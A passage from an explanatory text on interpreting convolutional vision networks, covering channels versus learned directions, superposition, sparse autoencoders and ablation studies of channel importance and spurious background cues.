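$$a_v(i,j) = \sum_k v_k\, a_k(i,j)$$

A single channel is a direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Suppose a layer has two channels, and a wheel gives them activations of 6 and 1, while a clock gives them 6 and 6. Neither channel detects wheels, because neither is more active for the wheel than for the clock. But the direction with weights 1 and −1 does detect them, because its activation is 5 for the wheel and 0 for the clock.

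A direction has top-activating images, just as a channel does. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet. The images that most activated a single unit shared a visible theme, such as a round stroke at the bottom of the digit. The images that most activated a random direction also shared a theme, such as a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in single units.

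Bau and colleagues consider two hypotheses. One is that nameable concepts turn up in almost any mixture of channels, in which case a single channel labeled "wheel" is no more special than any other mixture. The other is that such concepts are rare and training lines them up with single channels.

Szegedy and colleagues' evidence for the first hypothesis is weak. They judged the images by eye, gave no counts and looked only at the strongest activations. Similar photographs also produce similar activations throughout a layer, so if one picture of a dog ranks near the top in a random direction, other pictures of dogs probably do too. The top images can therefore look consistent even if the direction doesn't detect anything well.

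### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested the two hypotheses on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix *Q*, which replaced its 256 channels with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. Each new channel mixes all the old ones, with a typical weight of about 1/16.

The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transposed matrix *Q*ᵀ restores the original numbers. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's output and *g* is the rest of the network, then

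$$g'(r) = g(Q^{\top} r), \qquad r = Q f(x)$$

gives exactly the same answers as the original network. If concepts turned up in almost any direction, the rotated layer should match about as many of them as before.

The full rotation reduced the number of matched concepts by 80 per cent, counting each concept once if at least one channel passed Network Dissection's IoU cut-off. Smaller rotations reduced it less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* repeats the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene instead of 205 and one trained on ImageNet. The number of matched concepts fell in both.

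The same study tested whether a network can also learn from rotated activations. The researchers kept the convolutional layers of the scene network fixed and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with rotation and 51.9 per cent without it. So the later layers can use a concept about equally well whether or not it has its own channel.

These results are strong evidence against the first hypothesis, and one example may explain why Szegedy and colleagues concluded the opposite. The top images of one rotated direction for heads looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single channel's.

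### Why training might favour single channels

It matters which directions the channels of a convolutional layer represent, because ReLU acts on each channel separately and sets negative values to zero. The layer's weighted sums alone don't favour any set of directions, since the next layer could undo any rotation.

A layer that has to pass on how much wheel and how much grass there is at a position can give each its own channel, or it can use one channel for the sum and another for the difference, wheel minus grass.

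| Wheel | Grass | Separate channels after ReLU | Sum and difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 and 4 | 4 and 0 |

Separate channels preserve both amounts, but in the mixed channels the difference is negative in both rows, so ReLU sets it to zero and the next layer's input no longer shows whether there was a wheel. (Bau and colleagues avoided this loss by rotating the activations after ReLU.) Training for correct answers may therefore push concepts towards separate channels. This is only a plausible mechanism, because a network can also preserve the information in a mixed channel by adding a constant that keeps its values positive.

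The training method seems to matter too. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel during training, greatly reduced the number of concepts matched in AlexNet, although accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* suggests that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its channels. But batch normalisation does not entirely prevent channels from aligning with concepts, since ResNet uses it and matched the most concepts of the five designs.

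### Better directions than the channels

The rotation experiment compares channels with random directions, not with the best ones. In a space of 256 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction, with a typical cosine similarity of only 1/16. Even if every concept had a perfect direction that was not a channel, a random rotation would almost never find it. So channels can be much better than random directions and still worse than directions found by searching.

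The main reason to look for other directions is that many channels are polysemantic. In GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues describe channel 55 of layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its synthetic images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common pattern. This suggests that they don't share a feature that people overlook, as wheels, legs and paws might in the AlexNet channel. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had earlier reported similar mixtures in fully connected layers, including a unit whose synthetic image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub.

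Olah and colleagues suggest that such channels result from superposition, in which a network spreads a concept over several channels to store more concepts than it has channels. For example, four channels can hold six concepts if each concept activates a different pair.

| Concept | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
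| Cat leg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bookcase | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lemon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every channel responds to three concepts, and channel 1 would look just like the one in GoogLeNet. The next layer can still detect cat faces by adding the values of channels 1 and 2, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU. The result is 1 for a cat face and 0 for each of the other five concepts. The scheme fails when concepts appear together. If a cat's face and leg fall at the same position, channels 1, 2 and 4 are all active, and the same calculation on channels 2 and 4 wrongly detects a lemon.

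*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that a purely linear network would have trouble with such overlaps, and that nonlinearities keep them under control. ReLU can therefore encourage the network to align concepts with channels, but also let several concepts share a channel with little interference.

The best evidence for superposition in a vision network comes from a channel in layer 4c of GoogLeNet that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer, instead of keeping a separate car channel, spreads the car signal over several channels that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixture is not just a failure to separate them. Mixing them does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. This is only one traced example, so it can't show how many polysemantic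 channels have the same cause.

A layer can also have polysemantic channels without superposition, a distinction that *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes in its title. In the rotated AlexNet layer, the rotation mixed up all the channels without adding any concepts, so another rotation is enough to separate the concepts again. With superposition there are more concepts than channels, so no rotation can give each concept its own channel, and the list of directions has to be longer than the list of channels.

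### Clusters of activation patterns

In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) looked for patterns across all the channels of a layer at once. They ran photographs of one kind of vehicle through VGG16, took the list of channel activations at each of many map positions, and scaled each list to length 1. A clustering algorithm grouped similar lists. For cars, this produced 176 clusters in the fourth block.

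To use a cluster as a part detector, they measured how close a new list *x* was to the cluster's centre *c*. Because *x* has length 1,

$$\|x - c\|^2 = 1 + \|c\|^2 - 2\sum_k c_k x_k$$

so a short distance means a high weighted sum. Each cluster is therefore a direction, with the numbers in its centre as the weights.

For seven labelled points on cars, such as wheels and headlights, the best cluster for each had a mean average precision of 45 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the best single channel. A classifier trained on the labels reached 58 per cent. The gap between clusters and channels was wider on a more detailed set of 35 car parts, where clusters reached 53 per cent and channels 36 per cent. The layer has 512 channels, so the clusters' higher precision did not come from having more candidates to choose from. The researchers roughly estimated that 70 per cent of the clusters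 had images that looked alike, against 30 per cent of the channels.

The comparison still favours the clusters because they came from photographs of cars alone, while the channels are used for all 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. Each kind of object needs its own set of clusters, and somebody has to choose how many. With 64 clusters, the figure of 45 per cent fell to 40, and with 512 it rose to 48. Clusters can also have several meanings, and many responded to two or three similar-looking parts, such as a car's side and front windows. Others responded to background such as sky or railway tracks.

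### Learning the weights for a concept

If labelled images are available, a program can search directly for the best direction for each concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this with Broden. They kept Network Dissection's threshold *T<sub>k</sub>* for each channel but trained a set of weights *w* for each concept, and marked a position as showing the concept if

$$\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}[a_k > T_k] > 0$$

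where the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the channel is above its threshold and 0 otherwise.

A single channel is a weighted combination in which every other channel has weight zero, so the best combination can never do worse than the best single channel on the training images. It can do worse on new images if the weights fit chance features of the training set, so Fong and Vedaldi tested both on separate images. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the combination outlined the concept at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7 per cent of 682 concepts, and in the first layer for 91.6 per cent. For networks trained on labelled images, combining channels made the average score two to four times as high.

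Most of the benefit came from a modest number of channels. Performance peaked with 8 channels for parts and materials and with 16 for objects, but colours needed 128. The combinations also worked on photographs that a single channel missed entirely. For many pictures of dogs and trains, the best channel did not overlap the object, often because its activation never reached the threshold.

*Net2Vec* also examines how many concepts a single channel helps represent. Channel 66 in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Like the unit that responds to both cats and dogs, it looks polysemantic if the list of concepts contains only species names.

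The main drawback is that every concept needs labelled examples. For 133 concepts, the combination was worse at recognising whether an image contained the concept, and 103 of these had at most 20 training examples. The method also cannot discover concepts that the user didn't ask for. And if a trained combination detects wheels, the layer contains enough information to detect them, but the network itself may not combine the channels in this way.

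### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

Channel 55 could also get its cat faces and its car fronts from different channels in the layer before. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use such differences to split one channel into several "virtual" ones. For each of the channel's 100 top-activating images, they estimate how much every channel *i* in the preceding layer contributed:

$$R_i = A_i\, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

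An earlier channel's contribution to channel *k* is its activation multiplied by the rate at which channel *k* changes with it. If an earlier channel has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation raises channel *k* by 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. A clustering algorithm then groups the 100 images by the similarity of their contributions, and each group gets its own label. Hesse and colleagues later compared contributions in much the same way to study the channel for clocks and cauliflowers.

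In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the images that most strongly activated one channel split into printed letters and orcas, and those for another split into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. For a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 channels, dividing the images into two groups made each group clearly more uniform than the full set. For most of the others, it made less difference. Polysemantic channels therefore seem to be a substantial minority in this layer, at least among the strongest activations.

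PURE takes little compute because it trains no second network and needs only one partial backward pass per image. The user has to choose the number of groups, and two are too few for a channel that responds to three subjects. The method also starts from a single channel, so it cannot recover a concept that is spread over many channels.

Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP instead of people to judge the groups. This can mislead, because CLIP may separate images by subject even when the channel responds to the same feature in all of them. Channel 271, for example, responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, apparently because both have triangular shapes, but CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in separate groups.

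### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations with a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. It approximates the list of activations *x* at one position as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where the *d<sub>i</sub>* are the directions, *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is how active each one is, and *b* is a constant. Researchers call each direction, together with its activation, a feature. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing *x* accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. The list can be longer than the number of channels, so the method can in principle undo superposition, and it needs no labels.

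Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet, using two to eight times as many features as channels, and found the missing curve detectors. In the same layer as those detectors, one channel responds to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder split this channel into one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur.

Channel 359 in layer 3b, for example, responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each angle and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. In those, the third feature was weaker and the other two were stronger. This supports the idea that the channel combines two curve detectors, but it also means the features depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

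The training takes a lot of computation. Gorton used 5 billion lists of activations and, to save computing time, studied only some of the channels in the two deepest layers. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across more channels than these. Even the feature most concentrated in one group of channels in layer 3b had about a fifth of its weight outside that group. Gorton describes the work as an early report of examples and does not claim to have tested systematically whether features are clearer than channels.

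Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extends the method to the network's middle layers, with 16 times as many features as channels. Layer 4c has 512 channels and therefore 8,192 features, of which only 32 can be active at a position. They include features for animals in a particular position or facing a particular way. Training used about a billion lists of activations per layer. A common problem with long lists of features is that many never activate, up to 90 per cent in some autoencoders, and Bozoukov uses a design that reduces the number of inactive features. The evidence again consists of examples.

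An autoencoder's features also depend on other choices in training. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features for a ResNet-18. Its features became more consistent in what they responded to when the training gave more weight to the parts of the layer's output that were already consistent. Channels have the advantage that everyone who studies channel 359 is studying the same thing, whereas people who train their own autoencoders may get different lists of features.

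### Whether people find directions easier to read

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues made the most direct comparison with human viewers in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026). They asked 481 people to do the familiar task of choosing which of two photographs strongly activates a unit. They tested 80 channels in a ResNet-50 and 80 in a VGG16, each alongside a direction learned from the same layer.

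They found these directions by taking the 300 images that most activated a channel and approximating the whole layer's activations on those images with ten directions that have no negative weights. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

People can sometimes solve the usual version of this task by elimination, without recognising what the channel detects. In a second version, the researchers therefore matched the weakly activating images to the same or related ImageNet categories.

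| Network and version of the task | Correct with channels | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual version | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with directions than with channels in all three experiments. Scores for directions rose with layer depth (correlations of 0.35 for the ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16). The correlations for channels were weaker and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

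The gain is real but reveals less about a channel's whole behaviour than it seems to. If a channel responds to both letters and orcas, the procedure picks the direction for whichever is more common among its top images and leaves the other out. People unsurprisingly find the remaining subject easier to recognise. The experiment also tests only strong activations, and the researchers say their matching only partly removed the shortcut.

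Comparisons between networks also depend on whether channels or directions are tested. With channels, people did about equally well on the two networks, but with directions they did significantly better on the ResNet-50. In their later study of vision transformers, Colin and colleagues criticised earlier comparisons for relying on single units.

To explain the difference, Colin and colleagues measured how closely each learned direction *d* lines up with a single channel. For a layer with *p* channels, the score is

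$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \sum_k |d_k| \,\big/ \sqrt{\sum_k d_k^2}}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

The score is 1 if all the weight is on one channel and 0 if every channel has the same weight. The average was 0.40 for the ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, which the paper takes as a sign of more superposition in the ResNet-50. The score alone cannot establish this, because merely rotating a layer would also produce a low score. But it suggests how far these directions are from single channels. In a layer of 512 channels, a direction with equal weights on 195 of them and none on the rest would score 0.40. Real directions have unequal weights, so a few channels may still carry much of a concept, but a label for any one of them would usually describe only part of it.

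## What a channel contributes to the network's output

A label such as "wheel" describes the images that activate a channel. The network's output may not depend on that activity, because later layers can give the channel a large weight, give it no weight, or use it for bicycles but not for buses. To find out what a channel contributes, researchers change its activity and measure the effect on the output. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested what activates a channel instead, by editing a steam train out of a photograph and measuring the channel's activity.

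### Removing one channel at a time

Ablation usually sets a channel's output to zero and leaves the rest of the trained network unchanged. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes mean ablation, which replaces the output with the channel's average over the training data. Either way, the output no longer carries any information about the image, and the drop in performance measures how much the network relied on the channel.

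Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues applied zero ablation to the 256 channels in the fifth layer of AlexNet, the same channels that their two experts had examined by eye. For each kind of object, they compared the network's score for that object with and without a given channel. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the normal score for photograph *i* and *s<sub>i</sub><sup>j</sup>* is the score without channel *j*, the channel's importance is the average drop over the set *I* of all photographs of the object:

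$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \big(s_i - s_i^{\,j}\big)$$

A channel counted as important for a kind of object if its average drop exceeded two standard deviations of the layer's 256 values. On average, nine channels met this threshold for each kind of object. Across all 16 kinds, 105 different channels were important, so few channels were important for more than one or two kinds.

The count of nine is weak evidence by itself, because about six of the 256 values would pass this cut-off if they followed a bell curve around zero. Removing several channels at once gives better evidence.

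| Channels removed | Average number | Drop from an average score of 69.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All the important ones | 9 | 48.6 |
| All the others | 247 | 28.8 |

Nine channels therefore matter more than the other 247 together. Those 247 still contribute a good deal as a group, although most had individual effects so small that they looked like noise.

### Why important channels are easier to name

The experts had already recorded what each channel responded to, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues could compare the important channels with the whole layer.

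| What the channel responded to | All channels | Important channels |
|---|---|---|
| A part of the object | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, such as a piece of a part or several parts together | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing systematic | 78% | 18% |

(The columns don't reach 100 per cent, presumably because of "not sure" answers.)

For a typical object, about 18 channels respond to a part, nine are important for recognising the object, and about four fall into both groups. So roughly one in five part channels is important, compared with one in fifty of the rest. Part channels are therefore about ten times as likely as other channels to be important, but most still miss the cut-off.

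Looking only at the most important channels for an object can make part detectors seem much more common than they are. In the same figures, four in ten of these channels show a part and about three in four show something recognisable, whereas only one in 14 channels picked at random would show a part.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also measured the importance of the parts by blacking out one part in each photograph and recording the drop in score. Wheels were the only part that mattered much for bicycles, and the most important bicycle channels responded to wheels, some only to the bottom of the wheel. Doors and wheels mattered for cars, but windows mattered most for buses, perhaps because the wheels of buses are often hidden in this dataset. A channel labeled as a wheel detector can therefore differ in importance between cars and buses.

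Across all 105 parts, a part's importance correlated at 0.65 with how well the best combination of channels detected it. This fits the idea that networks learn detectors for the parts they need. However, importance correlated more strongly, at 0.87, with the part's size. Blacking out a large part removes more of the picture, and large parts were also easier to detect with the box formula, so size may explain much of the 0.65 correlation.

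### Whether the network needs selective channels

Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing channels that respond mainly to one class harms a network more than removing other channels. They removed single units from three networks: a small non-convolutional network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (very small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They compared each unit's class selectivity with how much its removal raised the network's overall error.

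Selective units were no more important than others. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where the more selective channels mattered less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels.

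Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed single channels from an AlexNet and a ResNet-18 and measured the accuracy for each class separately. When they removed a channel for beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

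An average over 365 classes hides such losses. If one class loses 50 points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points.

For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Chance inflates this result, because each channel is judged by its largest loss across 365 classes, and each loss is measured on only 200 photographs. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment by removing random directions in the same layer, where chance inflates the largest loss in the same way. The largest losses were smaller than those for single channels, so the channels seem to specialise.

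These results are consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues also found that selective channels mattered less for overall accuracy, but these channels mattered more for the class whose accuracy fell most when they were removed. Gale and colleagues note that the two sides used different measures of selectivity in earlier work, but that can't explain the difference here, because the 2018 reply used Morcos and colleagues' own index.

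### Removing several channels

Zhou and colleagues also removed channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of channels at random made almost no difference.

Bau and colleagues did a similar experiment on the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on scenes. They ranked the channels by how much removing each one worsened the network's recognition of a class in the training photographs, then removed whole groups of channels and tested the network on new photographs. They measured how well the network separates the class from all other scenes, with 50 per cent as chance. These are the results for ski resorts.

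| Channels removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels were labelled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". If the network hardly ever mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, the first three figures mean that it recognised 63, 28 and 7 per cent of the ski resorts. Removing the 20 most important channels had a similar effect across all 365 scenes, reducing accuracy for a class to 53.0 per cent on average.

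The last row is weak evidence that 20 channels were enough to recognise a ski resort, because the measure is lenient. A network could score 77.7 per cent by recognising nearly all ski resorts while also labelling 40 per cent of other scenes as ski resorts. Overall accuracy fell to 2.1 per cent, which suggests that the network's answers had become unreliable.

Bau and colleagues chose these channels by importance and looked up the labels afterwards, so the experiment shows that important channels often have sensible labels. It does not show that channels with sensible labels are important. The researchers did find that the channels with the best-fitting labels tended to be important for many classes, so measuring a channel's effect on one class can miss much of what it contributes.

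Removing channels can also improve accuracy on a class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that when 10 or 25 per cent of the filters in a layer of a VGG-19 were removed, accuracy fell sharply for some classes and rose for others.

### Training a network without selective channels

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a channel that it had during training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked a different question, whether a network has to develop selective channels at all. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

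$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\, \overline{SI}$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the network's channels. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

| Network and training data | Reduction in selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | no clear change |
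| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 20 times | fell by about 2 points |
| Network similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity made the networks less accurate. The ResNet-18's accuracy fell even with the weakest reward, and dropped to about 25 per cent with a strong one.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combination. As the penalty increased, that combination also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where its selectivity stayed about the same. Object channels are most common in the last layers, so the networks may still have detected the same things there without giving each its own channel.

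A network may depend on its bed channel even if it could have reached good accuracy without learning one. The training experiments show that selective channels are mostly unnecessary for good accuracy, but the ablation experiments show that some networks use them anyway. Leavitt and Morcos similarly point out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selectivity.

### Starting from the label

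A stricter test of a label is to use it to predict the effect of removing the channel. Zhou and colleagues came close to this with five AlexNets trained on the same scenes. They used a simple classifier to predict, from each channel's IoU with about 1,200 concepts, which of 365 scenes the channel's removal would harm most. After training on three of the networks, the classifier was right for 38.7 per cent of the channels in the other two, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing.

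Knowing what a channel responds to helps a lot in predicting which class depends on it, but the prediction is still wrong more often than right. Some contributions are hard to guess from a channel's label. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for example, a channel that responded to trade signs on a white background mattered most for recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 channels that best matched the label "tree", the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door channels added doors to buildings, often where there had been a window, but almost never to the sky or a tree. This is good evidence that the labels describe what the channels do. However, channels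 in a generator are active before the picture exists, so they help to draw trees rather than detect them.

A more recent test uses a region of a photograph instead of a word. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs an image from each channel for one photograph of a Birman cat, then ranks the channels by how much of the reconstruction's strength lies on the cat's tail. The researchers used this ranking to remove channels for all test photographs of Birmans. With 70 per cent of the channels removed, the network's probability for "Birman" was 0.61 if the channels concentrated on the tail were removed first, 0.88 if they were removed last, and 0.83 if the order was random.

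Those channels clearly matter more than average. This may be because they detect tails, or because they respond more to the cat than to its surroundings. Comparing them with channels for the head or paws would help to decide. The network remains fairly confident even when random removal leaves it with less than a third of its channels.

### A car channel made from windows and wheels

Ablation can show that the network's answer depends on a wheel channel without showing how. The weights between layers can show how, as they did for the curve channels. Each pair of channels in neighbouring convolutional layers has its own small grid of weights, which shows where activity in the earlier channel raises or lowers the later channel's activation.

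Olah and colleagues read the weights of the car channel in layer 4c of GoogLeNet in this way. Its inputs include channels for windows and for wheels. The weights favour windows in the upper part of the grid and wheels in the lower part, which is how they are arranged on a car. A very simplified version is

$$\text{car} = \max(0,\; \text{window above} + \text{wheel below} - 1)$$

If both inputs are 1, the result is 1. A window without a wheel gives 0, and so does a wheel above a window. The formula also predicts that ablating the wheel channel will keep the car channel at 0.

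These weights are evidence of the channel's role in the network, not just of what it responds to. A channel that detects grass or faces would be unlikely to have its strongest weights exactly where a car has wheels. But the weights don't show that the channel detects wheels specifically, because a channel that responds to anything round could serve the same purpose, as long as other round objects rarely appear under windows. As a further test, Olah and colleagues propose that anyone who understands such a circuit should be able to edit its weights and predict what will change.

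The channel's role is harder to follow in the next layer, where dog channels also carry the car signal, so removing one of them could also affect the recognition of cars. If two connected channels each have five meanings, a single set of weights has 25 possible pairs of meanings to connect.

### What ablation can miss

Removing channels one at a time can give misleading results when channels depend on or duplicate each other. Suppose channels A and B both respond to a photograph and together raise the score by 1.

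| How the next layer uses A and B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of them is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It needs both, like the car channel | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, single ablations suggest that neither channel matters. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the general point that a network can store information redundantly, so a negative ablation result alone is not evidence that a component is unimportant.

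In the second row, the separate losses add up to twice the actual loss. In AlexNet, the separate losses of 48.6 and 28.8 points add up to 77.4, more than the whole score of 69.2. This may be because they overstate the actual loss there too, or because the score falls below zero when all the channels are removed.

One remedy is to average a channel's effect over many different sets of the other channels. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes one such method, Neuron Shapley. In the example, it would give A and B half a point each in both rows. This divides the credit fairly but no longer shows whether the channels are duplicates or partners.

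The replacement value can also lower accuracy by itself. If the channel rarely takes that value, later layers receive an input unlike anything in training. Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that replacing channels with their average did more harm than replacing them with zero. This is probably because ReLU often sets a channel to zero anyway, whereas a map with the average value at every position may never occur. Removing 247 channels at once gives later layers an unnatural input with either value, so part of the 28.8-point loss may not reflect lost information.

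Setting a channel to zero is not always a neutral way to remove it. *What is Missing?* (2026) reports that most channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 also encode the absence of some concept, whose presence lowers their activation. Setting such a channel to zero can have the same effect on later layers as adding the concept to the image. Top-activating images don't show what the concept is, because they don't contain it.

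High activity can even count against a class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares patterns of activation with patterns of contribution in a vision transformer. Removing the contribution patterns for a class hurt that class more than others, but in the deeper half of the network, removing the activation patterns for a class hurt the other classes more. The result shows that the most active features for a class need not be the ones that support it, though it comes from a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network.

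### Background as a cue

A network can depend on a channel that detects something other than the object it is classifying. Suppose a grass channel fires on 90 of 100 training photographs of cows and 10 of 100 photographs of camels. Nine out of ten times it fires, the animal is a cow, so training will probably give the channel a positive weight for "cow". If the proportions are reversed in new photographs, with most cows on beaches and most camels in meadows, the channel will still detect grass correctly, but nine out of ten times it fires, the animal will be a camel.

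Only 4 per cent of the important channels in AlexNet responded to background, but Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used photographs cropped to a single object, which contain little background. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for channels that respond to background using whole photographs. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because the channels of such networks tend to be easier to interpret.

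In this network's last layer before the output, the score for a class is a constant plus the sum of each channel's average activation multiplied by a weight. The average contribution of channel *j* to class *i* is therefore

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

where the first factor is the channel's average activation on images that the network assigns to the class, and the second is the weight. This is exactly the average drop in score that zero ablation would cause, so there was no need to run the ablations.

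Singla and Feizi took the five channels with the highest contributions for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of class and channel. For each pair, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five images of the class that activated the channel most, with the active region highlighted. They also saw versions of these images altered to strengthen the response. Five workers judged whether the channel responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer counted.

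A channel that detected the main object counted as "core" for the class, and any other as "spurious". There were 1,000 core class-channel pairs and 160 spurious ones, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious channel. For the space bar, the miniskirt and the seat belt, all five channels were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends the count to all 1,000 classes and reports 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, in 357 classes.

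The word "spurious" can be misleading, because such a channel may be a useful cue. Drakes do spend much of their time on water. What matters is how much the answer depends on the cue. To measure this, Singla and Feizi used the channels' maps to add noise to particular regions of the photographs:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *z* is random noise, *m* is the map, with values between 0 and 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The symbol ⊙ means that each pixel's noise is multiplied by the map's value at that pixel. The method uses noise instead of black patches because black patches don't appear in training images, so a drop in accuracy could be caused by the patches themselves.

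An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4 per cent of the drakes in the original photographs. Weak noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while the same noise on the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. For 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious channel, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

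These tests show which regions an ordinary network relies on, but not which of its channels are responsible, because the maps come from the other network. They also show that a network can rely on spurious regions much more for one class than for another, even when it recognises both equally well. The ordinary network recognised every triumphal arch and every ostrich in the original photographs, but with strong noise on the spurious regions it recognised about 40 per cent of the arches and almost none of the ostriches.
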